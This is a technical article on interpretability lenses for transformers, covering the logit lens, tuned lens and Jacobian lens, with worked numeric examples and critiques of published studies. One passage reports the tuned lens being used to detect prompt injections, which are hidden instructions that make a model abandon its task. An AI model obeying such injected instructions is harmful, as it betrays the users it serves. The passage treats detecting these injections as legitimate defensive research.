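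The blog post suggests two reasons why this mostly doesn't happen in real models. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave a vector unchanged, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one large one. Both would make change gradual, so neither explains the abrupt step after the first block.

### What a reading can mean

In the small example, the lens gives "central" a probability of 0.50 after block 2. This can mean that $W_U$ decodes "central" from the vector, which is true by construction. A stronger claim is that "central" is the model's current best estimate of the next token, based on what it has computed so far. For that to be true, the lens's probabilities have to be right on average, and they have to change because later layers bring in more information about the text.

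An even stronger claim is that the later blocks use the vector as a guess, for example by checking "central" against the context and replacing it. Lens readings cannot establish this, because the lens leaves the later blocks out of the calculation. For this reason, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which applies the lens to transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, pairs its readings with interventions on the vectors.

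Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, ran an intervention that does not depend on any lens. They took the state at the answer position of a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and copied it into the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. When they did this in an early layer of Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but when they did it in a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative". Beyond a certain depth, the state therefore determines which kind of answer the remaining layers produce.

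They compared this depth with the layer at which a tuned lens, which adds a fitted correction for each layer, first ranked only valid options at the top. The two depths matched well in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B. But in Llama-3-8B, the readings contained invalid near misses such as "neutral", and the valid options reached the top later than the intervention implied. The later layers of Llama-3-8B could evidently use an answer before it dominated the readings.

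### Failures and bias on other models

The lens worked less well on many models released after GPT-2. nostalgebraist found in 2021 that it failed on the GPT-Neo family and tried to repair it by passing the intermediate state through the last block before decoding. Belrose and colleagues tested this version on GPT-Neo-2.7B and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. They also found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. So the input token does not disappear early in all transformers, at least as the lens shows it.

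The lens's readings can be biased even where they look sensible. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each vocabulary entry over a large set of texts and compared these averages with those of the model's final predictions. The KL divergence between the two was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, it was 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times as large.

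Belrose and colleagues use a betting argument to explain why such a bias matters. Suppose the final layer gives "the" an average probability of 5%, which is also how often it occurs, and the lens gives it 0.5% at layer 10. At the lens's odds, a ticket that pays one dollar if the next token is "the" costs half a cent. Someone who bought a ticket at every position, without looking at the text, would earn an average of 4.5 cents per ticket. A rational estimate can change as information arrives, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change beforehand. The biased readings change in a predictable direction, so they are not good evidence of a belief that the model updates layer by layer.

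A lens can pass the test without being informative. For example, a method that returned the overall token frequencies for every text would have no bias, but its output would contain no information about any particular state.

This bias can arise because the lens replaces the later blocks' additions with zero, though their average over many texts may be far from zero. Suppose that block 3 in the small example adds $(-4, 2)$ for every input. This addition doesn't depend on the Eiffel Tower, so a fair reading of any earlier state should include it. Including it after block 1 gives $(4, 0) + (-4, 2) = (0, 2)$, for which the probability of "Paris" is already 0.61. The apparent shift from "the" to "central" to "Paris" would be an artefact of leaving out a constant. A token can therefore first appear at the top of the readings well after the model has computed everything about the text that favours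 it.

### Readings on newer models

The lens is easy to apply to newer models because the formula stays the same. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) describes a toolkit that applies it to Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 and also records the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers. The paper's only example is from Llama-2-7B, so it gives no evidence of how good the readings are on the newer models.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) make a more systematic comparison in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*. To find out whether a model could save time by stopping at an intermediate layer, they decoded each layer with the output matrix and measured how similar the logits were to the final ones. The prompts came from four benchmarks of science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The similarity rose early and smoothly in Llama-2-7B, but in Llama-3-8B and the Qwen models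 it stayed fairly low for most layers and rose sharply near the end.

They then let each model stop as soon as its logits were similar enough to the final ones, a test that requires already knowing the final output. The table gives the largest share of layers the models could skip with an accuracy loss of at most 5%.

| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU (general knowledge) | Layers skipped, GSM8K (mathematics) |
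|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models have fewer redundant layers. This is the right reading if the goal is to save time, but the results are ambiguous for interpretation. Late convergence can mean that the model computes its prediction late, or that it computes the prediction early but represents it in coordinates that $W_U$ does not decode.

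GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is an exception to the trend. Its logits resembled the final ones at every depth, although the ten highest-ranked tokens kept changing. Wei and colleagues take this to mean that its probabilities settle early. But they used cosine similarity, which, unlike softmax, changes when every logit rises by the same amount. The logits $(12, 11, 10)$ and $(10, 11, 12)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but rank the three tokens in opposite orders. An offset shared by all the logits may therefore partly explain why similarity was high while the top ten kept changing. In Qwen2-7B, the logit similarity was low or even negative in most layers, while the overlap in the top ten grew in later layers.

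The lens's accuracy at a given layer can differ widely between models, even on the same task. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applies the lens to two models that take speech as input. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the readings reached 40% accuracy in the middle layers, while for Kimi-Audio, accuracy was zero before layer 19 and then climbed quickly to almost 100%. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated.

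### Frequent tokens in the early layers

Gupta and colleagues propose that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them as information about the context builds up. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. By the final layer, almost 80% of these early predictions had changed. This seems similar to the shift from token frequencies to context that checkpoints go through during training.

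However, this result comes from the tuned lens. When Gupta and colleagues used the plain logit lens on the same kind of states, they found the opposite, with rare tokens (those outside the 1,000 most frequent) dominating the early layers. They attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode these states. A nearly arbitrary top token is likely to be rare because rare tokens make up most of the vocabulary.

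The frequent tokens may plausibly be the model's own predictions, but they could also come from the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output. If the lens can extract little about the context from an early state, it does best by returning something close to the average output, in which frequent tokens rank highest. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the lens's training favours frequent tokens by reducing the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000. It was still the second most common top token in the early layers. This makes a simple frequency bias in the loss unlikely, but the lens could still be returning something close to that average.

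It is also unclear whether these early readings are unigram or bigram predictions, because Gupta and colleagues sorted tokens only by overall frequency. After most English nouns, the most likely next tokens are commas, full stops and words such as "of" and "and", so a perfect bigram table would also often rank very frequent tokens first. Separating the two would require comparing each reading with the bigram distribution for its current token. For example, after "Barack", a unigram prediction would be "the" or a comma, while a bigram prediction would be "Obama".

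### Do multilingual models work in English?

Researchers have also used the lens to study which language a model works in internally. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B continue a French sentence about a boat gliding over water. Before the model produced the French words for "water", "lake" and "sun", their English equivalents appeared in the lens's readings of intermediate layers. No English equivalents appeared for words such as "du" and "le".

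Schut and colleagues then took 720 sentences generated by each of four models and checked whether the words' English equivalents had appeared in the lens readings. For Mandarin, the share of words whose equivalents had appeared ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B, whose training focused on English. The Mandarin results are the easiest to interpret because French, German and Dutch share some spellings with English, such as Dutch "water", and lens readings don't show which language such a word belongs to.

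To get evidence that does not depend on the lens, they steered the output towards a topic by adding vectors to the residual stream. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language, which supports the view that the models choose topics in an English-centred space. Alternatively, English may give cleaner vectors because the models know it best. In either case, the experiment does not test whether later layers use the English word that appears in a particular reading.

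*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) shows how much the answer depends on the method. It examines the same states with the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a statistical model of where each language's states lie in the vector space. On open-ended questions in other languages, the logit lens gave English substantially more probability than the other two methods. The gap was widest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. The tuned lens may instead underestimate English, since it learns to predict the final output, which is in the target language.

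Despite these disagreements, the English readings carry some information. When Bayazit and colleagues compared only the known translations of a word, Llama-2-7B still gave English considerable weight, while Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B gave it less. The differences between models thus seem to reflect their training. The absolute amount of English is less reliable because the logit lens systematically overrates some vocabulary entries, possibly including English words.

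If a model works in one internal language, disrupting that language should probably hurt its answers. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested this by adding long passages in English, Japanese or Chinese to the prompts of Qwen2.5, Gemma3 and LLM-jp-3, and using the lens to measure how consistently each model kept to one language. On questions about geography and culture, the correlation between inconsistency and accuracy ranged from −0.97 to 0.98, depending on the model and the languages. The paper concludes that consistency is not always necessary for good performance. This is weak evidence in either direction, because each correlation rests on only five prompt lengths, and Gemma3's inconsistency scores varied only between 0.01 and 0.03.

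### Correct answers in the last layers

The decoding method DoLa is based on the assumption that factual knowledge enters the prediction gradually, in the later layers. It compares the final distribution with the logit-lens distribution from whichever earlier layer differs most from it, and favours the tokens whose probability has grown by the largest factor. Suppose a correct answer rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and a wrong one from 0.30 to 0.40. The wrong answer has the higher final probability, but DoLa ranks the correct one higher because its probability has grown by a factor of 3 instead of 1.33.

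Chuang and colleagues, who developed the method, reported results only for Llama 1 models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested it on ten models from seven families, including one from Llama 1, and chose the best settings for each model. These are some of their results on two tests of factual accuracy:

| Model | TruthfulQA, without and with DoLa | FACTOR, without and with DoLa |
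|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26%, 32% | 58%, 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23%, 26% | 51%, 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32%, 32% | 76%, 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39%, 37% | 69%, 68% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44%, 39% | 82%, 82% |

DoLa gave little or no gain on models other than Llama 1 and Pythia. To find out why, Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both were very low at first, then rose sharply at the same layer. When this happens, a token's growth factor depends mostly on its tiny early probability. If the correct answer rises from 0.0002 to 0.40 and the wrong one from 0.0001 to 0.30, DoLa scores the wrong one higher because of a 0.0001 difference in early readings that may be meaningless.

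In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that the last layers can override a correct answer. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word, with correct answers spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3. The models did hardly better than the 33% expected from guessing, and Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1. But linear probes trained on the state at the end of the word recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, including when the model went on to answer wrongly. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, the Qwen2.5-3B probes were less than 80% accurate.

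To see what happens to this information, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last attention layer widened the gap by about 9 percentage points and the last feed-forward layer by about 8. In LLaMA3.2-3B, almost all of the effect came from the last feed-forward layer, which widened the gap by about 7.5 points.

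The gap can widen without the correct answer being suppressed, though. If both answers start at a probability of 0.001, and the correct one ends at 0.2 and the wrong one at 0.5, the gap grows from 0 to 0.3 even though the correct answer has become 200 times as likely. Datta and colleagues also looked only at cases where the model answered wrongly, so the gap had to be positive at the end, and some widening was to be expected.

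The evidence that the correct count is present early also comes from the trained probes, not the lens. The state may encode the count in a form that $W_U$ does not decode into a digit. The last layers would then be failing to convert the count, rather than suppressing a correct answer. Datta and colleagues have one piece of evidence for active suppression that does not require decoding intermediate states. They ran Qwen2.5-3B on a second prompt with a different correct answer and replaced the output of one late attention head with its output from the original prompt. If the head helped with counting, the replacement should have moved the prediction towards the original answer. Instead, the prediction moved away from it by a modest 10–15% of the difference between the two prompts.

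When a model gets a question wrong, the logit lens can sometimes still decode the correct answer from its intermediate activations. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports this for 26.8–33.4% of failures in five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A trained probe decoded the answer in 25.1–27.7% of failures, but a control with randomised labels reached 11.5–13.5%, so a fair part of the probe's success could be chance. The lens has no labels to randomise, so it would need a different control, such as measuring how often it decodes an equally common wrong answer from the same activations.

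## Fitting a translation for each layer: the tuned lens

When the logit lens gives nonsense for a layer, the layer may still hold information about the next token in coordinates that $W_U$ does not decode. Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023, after the logit lens had failed on several families of models. It fits a map from each layer's coordinates to the final layer's. But a map fitted to predict the model's output may also perform some of the later layers' computation.

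### Why layers may use different coordinates

A model can rotate its vectors between layers without changing its output, and training rewards only the output.

Take the model of width 2 from the logit lens example, where the rows of $W_U$ are $(2, 0)$ for "the", $(1.2, 1.6)$ for "central" and $(0, 2)$ for "Paris". On one text the final state is $(0, 5)$, which favours "Paris". On another it is $(4, 3)$, which favours "central". Now suppose that the state before the last block is always the final state rotated clockwise by 90 degrees. It is then $(5, 0)$ on the first text and $(3, -4)$ on the second, and the logit lens gives "the" both times:

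| Reading before the last block | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | "the" (0.72) | "the" (0.91) |
| Logit lens after adding $(-2, 6)$ | "central" (0.50) | "central" (0.50) |
| Logit lens after rotating back | "Paris" (0.61) | "central" (0.50) |
| Model's final output | "Paris" (0.61) | "central" (0.50) |

The last block adds $(-5, 5)$ on the first text and $(1, 7)$ on the second. Adding the average of the two, $(-2, 6)$, does not solve the problem. It gives $(3, 6)$ and $(1, 2)$, which point in the same direction, so both texts get the same reading. The matrix

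$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns $(5, 0)$ into $(0, 5)$ and $(3, -4)$ into $(4, 3)$, which restores the right token for each text. These two pairs of states determine all four entries of $A$, so an analyst could find the matrix by fitting it, without knowing that the model rotates anything.

### Evidence that coordinates drift

To look for such changes in a real model, Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for each layer of Pythia 12B. Each matrix records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together across texts. They compared the matrices by cosine similarity, treating each one as a long vector. From layer 4 onwards, two coordinates with very large variance dominated the comparison. When they removed those two, the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. The final layer's covariance often differed sharply from that of the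 layers just before it. This is a particular problem for the logit lens because $W_U$ is adapted to the final layer.

Coordinates with very large values can also distort the logit lens's output, because they make the normalisation shrink the other coordinates. The state $(3, 4, 100)$ has a root mean square of 57.8, so RMSNorm shrinks its first two entries to 0.05 and 0.07. If a later layer cancels the 100, RMSNorm instead gives 1.04 and 1.39 for the same two entries, so a lens applied before the cancellation would greatly understate them.

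Covariance is an imperfect measure of drift. If one coordinate has a variance of 9 and the other a variance of 1, a 90-degree rotation swaps the variances, and the similarity between the old and new covariances drops to 0.22. But if both coordinates have the same variance, the rotation leaves the covariance unchanged. The measure also can't distinguish old information in new coordinates from new information, since both can change the covariance.

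### How the lens works

The researcher freezes the model and gives each layer a translator, consisting of a $d \times d$ matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$. The translator changes the state, and the model's own final normalisation and unembedding then decode the result:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big( W_U\, N(A_\ell x^\ell + b_\ell) \big) .$$

The vector $b_\ell$ can supply the average of what the later blocks add, which the logit lens replaces with zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ can correct for rotated or rescaled coordinates. Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity and adjusts both to minimise

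$$\mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( p \,\|\, q_\ell \big) \right] ,$$

where $p$ is the model's final distribution at the same position. The actual next token in the text plays no part in this loss.

Belrose and colleagues trained the translators for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million in total, mostly from validation text that the models had not been trained on. Training a full set took less than an hour on eight GPUs. Keeping the model's own $W_U$ leaves far fewer parameters to train. With a width of 1,000 and a vocabulary of 50,000, a translator has about a million parameters, whereas a new unembedding for each layer would have 50 million. The new unembeddings that the researchers trained needed more steps and often ended with worse perplexity.

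### Results on the models of 2023

The tests covered GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia, OPT and BLOOM. In Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its results varied less between separately trained models. In BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens did better whether or not both lenses passed the state through the last block.

The logit lens is the tuned lens with $A_\ell$ equal to the identity and $b_\ell$ equal to zero, so fitting them was almost guaranteed to give some improvement in the match to the final output. But the comparison does show that a linear correction recovers a lot. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave plausible predictions in layers where the logit lens had failed.

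Belrose and colleagues also found much less bias in the tuned lens than in the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B. The training objective explains why. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to $b_\ell$ must be zero. Leaving the normalisation aside, this means that

$$W_U^{\top}\, \mathbb{E}\left[ q_\ell - p \right] = 0 .$$

The average error therefore has no component that $W_U$ could correct. This imposes only $d$ conditions on $V$ average errors, so the averages need not match exactly, but large systematic errors should disappear. Gupta and colleagues later confirmed that a token's average probability under the tuned lens matched its average in the final output of Pythia-6.9B. They offer this as evidence that the lens does not artificially favour frequent tokens. But training pushes the averages together in any case, so the match is weak evidence about what an early layer contains.

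### Transfer to other layers and models

A translator fitted to one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest rise in cross-entropy. The rise tended to be larger when the two layers' covariances were less similar (rank correlation −0.78). This supports the idea that the translators correct for gradual drift, as does a second experiment. When Belrose and colleagues deleted one block at a time from Pythia 6.9B, only deleting the first did serious damage. Neighbouring layers must therefore use similar coordinates, apart from the change in the first layer, where Chang and Bergen also found a large rotation.

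Translators also transferred to a fine-tuned model. The researchers fitted them to LLaMA 13B and applied them to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, using Vicuna's own unembedding. On conversations, the results did not differ significantly from those of translators fitted to Vicuna itself. On general text, the KL divergence from Vicuna's output rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte. This worst case is not negligible, since it amounts to 1.2 bits for a four-byte token, though Belrose and colleagues consider the effect of fine-tuning minimal.

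### Causal basis extraction

A fitted map could match the model's output by using features of the state that the model itself doesn't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that most influence the lens's output and then checks whether they also influence the model's output.

To erase a direction $v$ (a vector of length 1), they replace the state's component along it with the average component over many texts:

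$$x' = x + v v^{\top} (\bar{x} - x) .$$

The influence of $v$ on the lens is the average KL divergence between its readings of $x$ and $x'$. The method searches for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The researchers then erase each direction from the model's own state, let the remaining layers run, and measure how much the final output changes.

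At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the tuned lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. Erasing any direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, even when the direction had almost no influence on the lens, so the lens misses some of what the later layers use.

Some of the correlation may come from variance alone. If a component varies widely between texts, replacing it with its average changes the state a lot, which is likely to affect both the lens and the model. A second test compared the kind of change as well as its size. The researchers took the ten most influential directions in a layer of Pythia 160M, replaced the state's components along them with those from a different text, and compared the shifts in the lens's output and the model's final output. The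 shifts agreed more closely in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

Together, the tests are good evidence that the tuned lens relies on directions that the later layers also use, but they don't establish what those directions represent at the layer being read.

### Early applications

Belrose and colleagues used the readings from all layers of Pythia 12B to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a prompt to make a model ignore its task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that used the middle layer's activations without a lens also scored 1.00 and did at least as well as the tuned lens on nearly every other task. With the tuned lens, detection was close to perfect on five of the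 nine tasks. On four of those five, the injection had reduced the model's accuracy to 6.5% or less, so the detector may have been responding partly to the changed answers.

The researchers also used the tuned lens to relate depth to training. For each question in eleven sets, they recorded the layer at which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing and the training step after which the full model's answer stopped changing. The two were positively correlated in every set, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. The logit lens gave a higher correlation than the tuned lens in three of the eleven sets. As measured by the lens, questions that take the model longer to learn tend to need more layers.

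### Use and tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the method much as Belrose and colleagues described it. *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses it alongside the logit lens to study whether a model's internal states indicate that its answer is correct. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trains new translators for models that answer questions about images, using all the original settings.

Gupta and colleagues used the released translators to measure how early different kinds of token appear. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, when the model's final prediction was a word such as "the", that word first ranked top at around layer 5. Nouns and verbs first ranked top closer to layer 20. For correct answers three tokens long, such as "New York City", the first token emerged at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Gupta and colleagues conclude that later tokens of an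 answer need less computation. This is plausible because "City" is easy to predict after "New York", but for the same reason a fitted translator can easily predict "City" from a state that contains little more than "New York".

Two studies found little benefit from the fitted map. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when open models can explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 BoolQ prompts, and its results did not change significantly. That check used one random seed and only some of the layers. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to the vectors that represent parts of an image inside a language model, and measured the share of readings that were interpretable. Across four combinations of a language model and an image encoder, the tuned lens scored 1.8 percentage points higher than the logit lens in one and lower in the other three.

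The training data may explain some of this, since *LatentLens* used only 1.15 million image tokens, compared with 66 million text tokens in the original work. The objective is also a poor fit, because a translator learns to predict the model's next-token output at an image position, and that output may not describe that part of the image.

### Does the layer hold the answer, or does the map supply it?

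The main objection to the tuned lens is that the loss alone doesn't show whether $A$ translates an answer or computes it. To see this with the rotated states from the first example, let $(5, 0)$ mean that the text is about France, and let the last block look up the capital and produce $(0, 5)$, which decodes to "Paris". The numbers are the same as before, so training finds the same matrix $A$. The lens now outputs "Paris" one block early, before the model has computed the capital, because $A$ does the lookup itself.

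The objection applies in general because the loss rewards forecasting. If the map could be any function of the state, the best reading would be the model's final distribution averaged over all positions with that state:

$$q_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\, p \mid x^\ell \,\right] .$$

The tuned lens fits an affine map at each layer to estimate the model's final prediction from that layer's state. The estimate can use anything in the state that correlates with the final prediction. It also passes the betting test that the logit lens fails, because its average over all texts equals the average final output. Passing the test is therefore not evidence that the layer itself has made the prediction.

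The linear map that Chang and Bergen fitted between the embeddings and unembeddings of Pythia 1B is an extreme case, because it produced something close to a bigram prediction before any layer had computed anything.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the tuned lens's objective as correlational rather than causal. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, and they consider it less useful than the logit lens for studying internal computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) repeat the objection, but both rely on Gurnee and colleagues' evidence, so they don't independently confirm it.

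Fitting can also make meaningless vectors look more meaningful. Belrose and colleagues decoded the main directions in the weights of Pythia 125M's attention heads and scored how closely related the top-ranked tokens were. The score rose from 0.116 with the logit lens to 0.167 with the tuned lens. But it also rose from 0.070 to 0.116 for randomly shuffled weights, so shuffled weights looked as interpretable under the tuned lens as real ones did under the logit lens. The gap between real and shuffled weights hardly changed. Belrose and colleagues warn that a comparison without shuffled weights would greatly exaggerate the tuned lens's benefit.

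### The defence and what it leaves open

Belrose and colleagues argue that a probe trained on correct answers might learn facts that the model hasn't learned. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, so its training doesn't reward learning more than the model has. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) repeats this argument and contrasts the ordinary tuned lens with a version trained on the true probabilities of artificial sequences, which lacks this safeguard.

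The argument suggests that the tuned lens doesn't add knowledge from outside the model. If a model outputs "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, training doesn't push its lens toward "Canberra". But the argument doesn't show at which layer the model computes its answer. If the model outputs "Paris" as the capital of France, the lens may learn to predict "Paris" at earlier layers, even if only the last block computes that answer.

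The causal tests also can't show whether the layer already contains the lens's answer or the lens derives it. In the France example, erasing the direction for France would change both the lens's prediction and the model's answer, because both derive "Paris" from it. Replacing France with Japan would change both to "Tokyo". The lens would pass both tests even though the layer contains only the country.

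In another of the original experiments, the researchers gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models prompts containing wrongly answered examples. The accuracy of the tuned lens's readings peaked at an early layer and then fell to chance by the last one. The early readings were therefore often right where the final answer was wrong, which shows that the lens does not simply give the final output early. However, the translators had been trained on ordinary text, in which a state like this usually leads to the right answer. The result is therefore consistent with the lens either decoding an answer already in the state or predicting what usually follows from it.

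An affine map is also limited in what it can compute, so skipping ahead is harder when the remaining steps are strongly non-linear. For the same reason, the tuned lens can miss real progress towards an answer and show it too late, as well as too early. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that an attention head's output may favour the answer only after a later feed-forward layer has transformed it. Both the logit lens and the tuned lens would then give the head a low score.

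Finding out which requires an experiment that uses the state in a different context. If a state from a question about France's capital is copied into a prompt that asks for a country's language, and the model answers "French", the state still holds the country, not only "Paris". Gupta and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they moved states from sentiment questions into multiple-choice questions. In three of their four models, the timing of the tuned lens's readings matched the experiment, so the lens was not showing answers before the model reached them. But the options in those tasks were known from the prompt, and the model did not have to derive an intermediate fact. Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens skips ahead when the model does have to derive one.

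## Averaging derivatives: the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, an alternative to the tuned lens that needs no training. Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes to the residual stream at each layer affect the final residual stream, and averaged this effect over many texts. The lens is named after the Jacobian, the matrix that describes these effects.

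### Computing the lens

Let $x^\ell_t$ be the residual stream at position $t$ after block $\ell$, and let $x^L_{t'}$ be the final residual stream at position $t'$. The derivative of $x^L_{t'}$ with respect to $x^\ell_t$ is a $d \times d$ matrix. If raising entry $j$ of $x^\ell_t$ by 0.01 raises entry $i$ of $x^L_{t'}$ by 0.03, the number in row $i$ and column $j$ is about 3. The lens uses the average of these matrices,

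$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}} \left[ \frac{\partial x^L_{t'}}{\partial x^\ell_t} \right] .$$

The average covers all source positions $t$, all target positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that resemble the model's training text. The result is one fixed matrix per layer. To read a state, the analyst multiplies it by this matrix and applies the model's own output stage:

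$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big( W_U\, N(J_\ell\, x^\ell) \big) .$$

With $J_\ell$ equal to the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

Computing the matrix takes $d$ backward passes per text, one for each entry of the final vector. Each pass gives one row of the matrix for every layer. The published procedure sums the derivatives over target positions instead of averaging them. For sequences of equal length, this only multiplies $J_\ell$ by a constant, which the final normalisation divides out.

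When the source and target are the same position, the derivative always includes the identity matrix, because the residual stream carries the earlier vector forward unchanged, and the later layers add the remaining terms. Near the end of the model few layers remain, so $J_\ell$ approaches a multiple of the identity and the J-lens approaches the logit lens. When the target is a later position, there is no identity term, because the source can affect the target only through attention.

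### A disposition to say a word

Because the lens includes later target positions, it measures how a state affects later predictions as well as the next one. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) gives an example. In the text "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", including "basketball" and "Chicago". Neither is a likely next token there, but an attention head can fetch "basketball" a few tokens later, when it is needed to predict the next word. Strengthening "basketball" in the state at "Jordan" therefore raises its logit at "of", and the derivative includes this effect.

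A sequence of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of source and target positions, and the two positions are the same in only 128 of them. Those 128 probably contribute more to the average than their number suggests, because they include the identity term. Even so, the average reflects what a state makes the model more likely to output anywhere in the rest of the sequence, not only as the next token.

The readings are also not estimates of the model's output probabilities. A linear approximation of the final state around some typical state $\bar{x}$ would have the form

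$$f(x) \approx f(\bar{x}) + J\,(x - \bar{x}) .$$

The lens keeps $Jx$ and drops the constant part, which contains much of what the later layers add regardless of the text. Softmax still turns the result into numbers that sum to one, but only their ranking is useful.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the idea of a disposition by adding lens vectors to a model's states. A token's lens vector at layer $\ell$ is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. When they added the lens vector for "lightning" to the states at the user's message, the model did not say "lightning" until the point in its reply where it described the thought. Across 100 concepts, the model named the added concept in most trials. The vector therefore affects what the model says when the context calls for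 it, which a next-token prediction would not do.

### Why a derivative differs from a fitted map

Suppose a state has two entries, each 1 or −1, which agree in 99% of texts, and the model's output equals the first entry. A regression with a small penalty on large weights (0.1 times the sum of their squares) gives the first entry a weight of 0.56 and the second 0.39. The derivative of the output is 1 with respect to the first entry and 0 with respect to the second, however often they agree. In a rare text where the entries are −1 and 1, the derivatives correctly predict an output of −1, but the regression predicts −0.17.

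With enough text and no penalty, the regression would find the correct weights in this case. But more text does not help if later layers bring in related information from elsewhere. If an attention head adds a number from another position that nearly always equals the second entry, the best fit gives the second entry a weight close to 1, even though changing that entry would not affect the output. A tuned lens can make the same mistake.

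Nanda adds that a derivative describes a very small change, which doesn't trigger new processing in the later layers. In his view, the lens therefore shows what the state contains without the associations the model would later compute.

This holds for processing that is not yet active, but the derivative does include processing that is already active. In the earlier France example, the last block looks up the capital by rotating every state by 90 degrees, and the derivative of that step is the rotation matrix. The J-lens would therefore be identical to the tuned lens and output "Paris" one block too early.

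In practice, averaging over contexts protects the J-lens, because a real model looks up a capital only when the context requires one. Suppose that strengthening "France" in a state raises the logit of "Paris" by 1 in 2% of contexts and the logit of "France" by 1 in 20%. The average effects are 0.02 and 0.20, so the lens ranks "France" well above "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues also consider averaging essential, because a derivative from a single text mixes the general tendency to say a word with the word's use in that text.

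Averaging can hide a component's effects. If a component raises the logit of "yes" in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average derivative is zero, although it matters in every context. A derivative can also be near zero because a component's effect has levelled off. When an attention head already gives 99.9% of its attention to one token, slightly raising that token's score changes almost nothing, but removing the score would change a lot.

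### Readings at different depths

Gurnee and colleagues give depth in Sonnet 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. From about 38 to 92, they are often words for concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output, and in the last few layers they switch to the next token.

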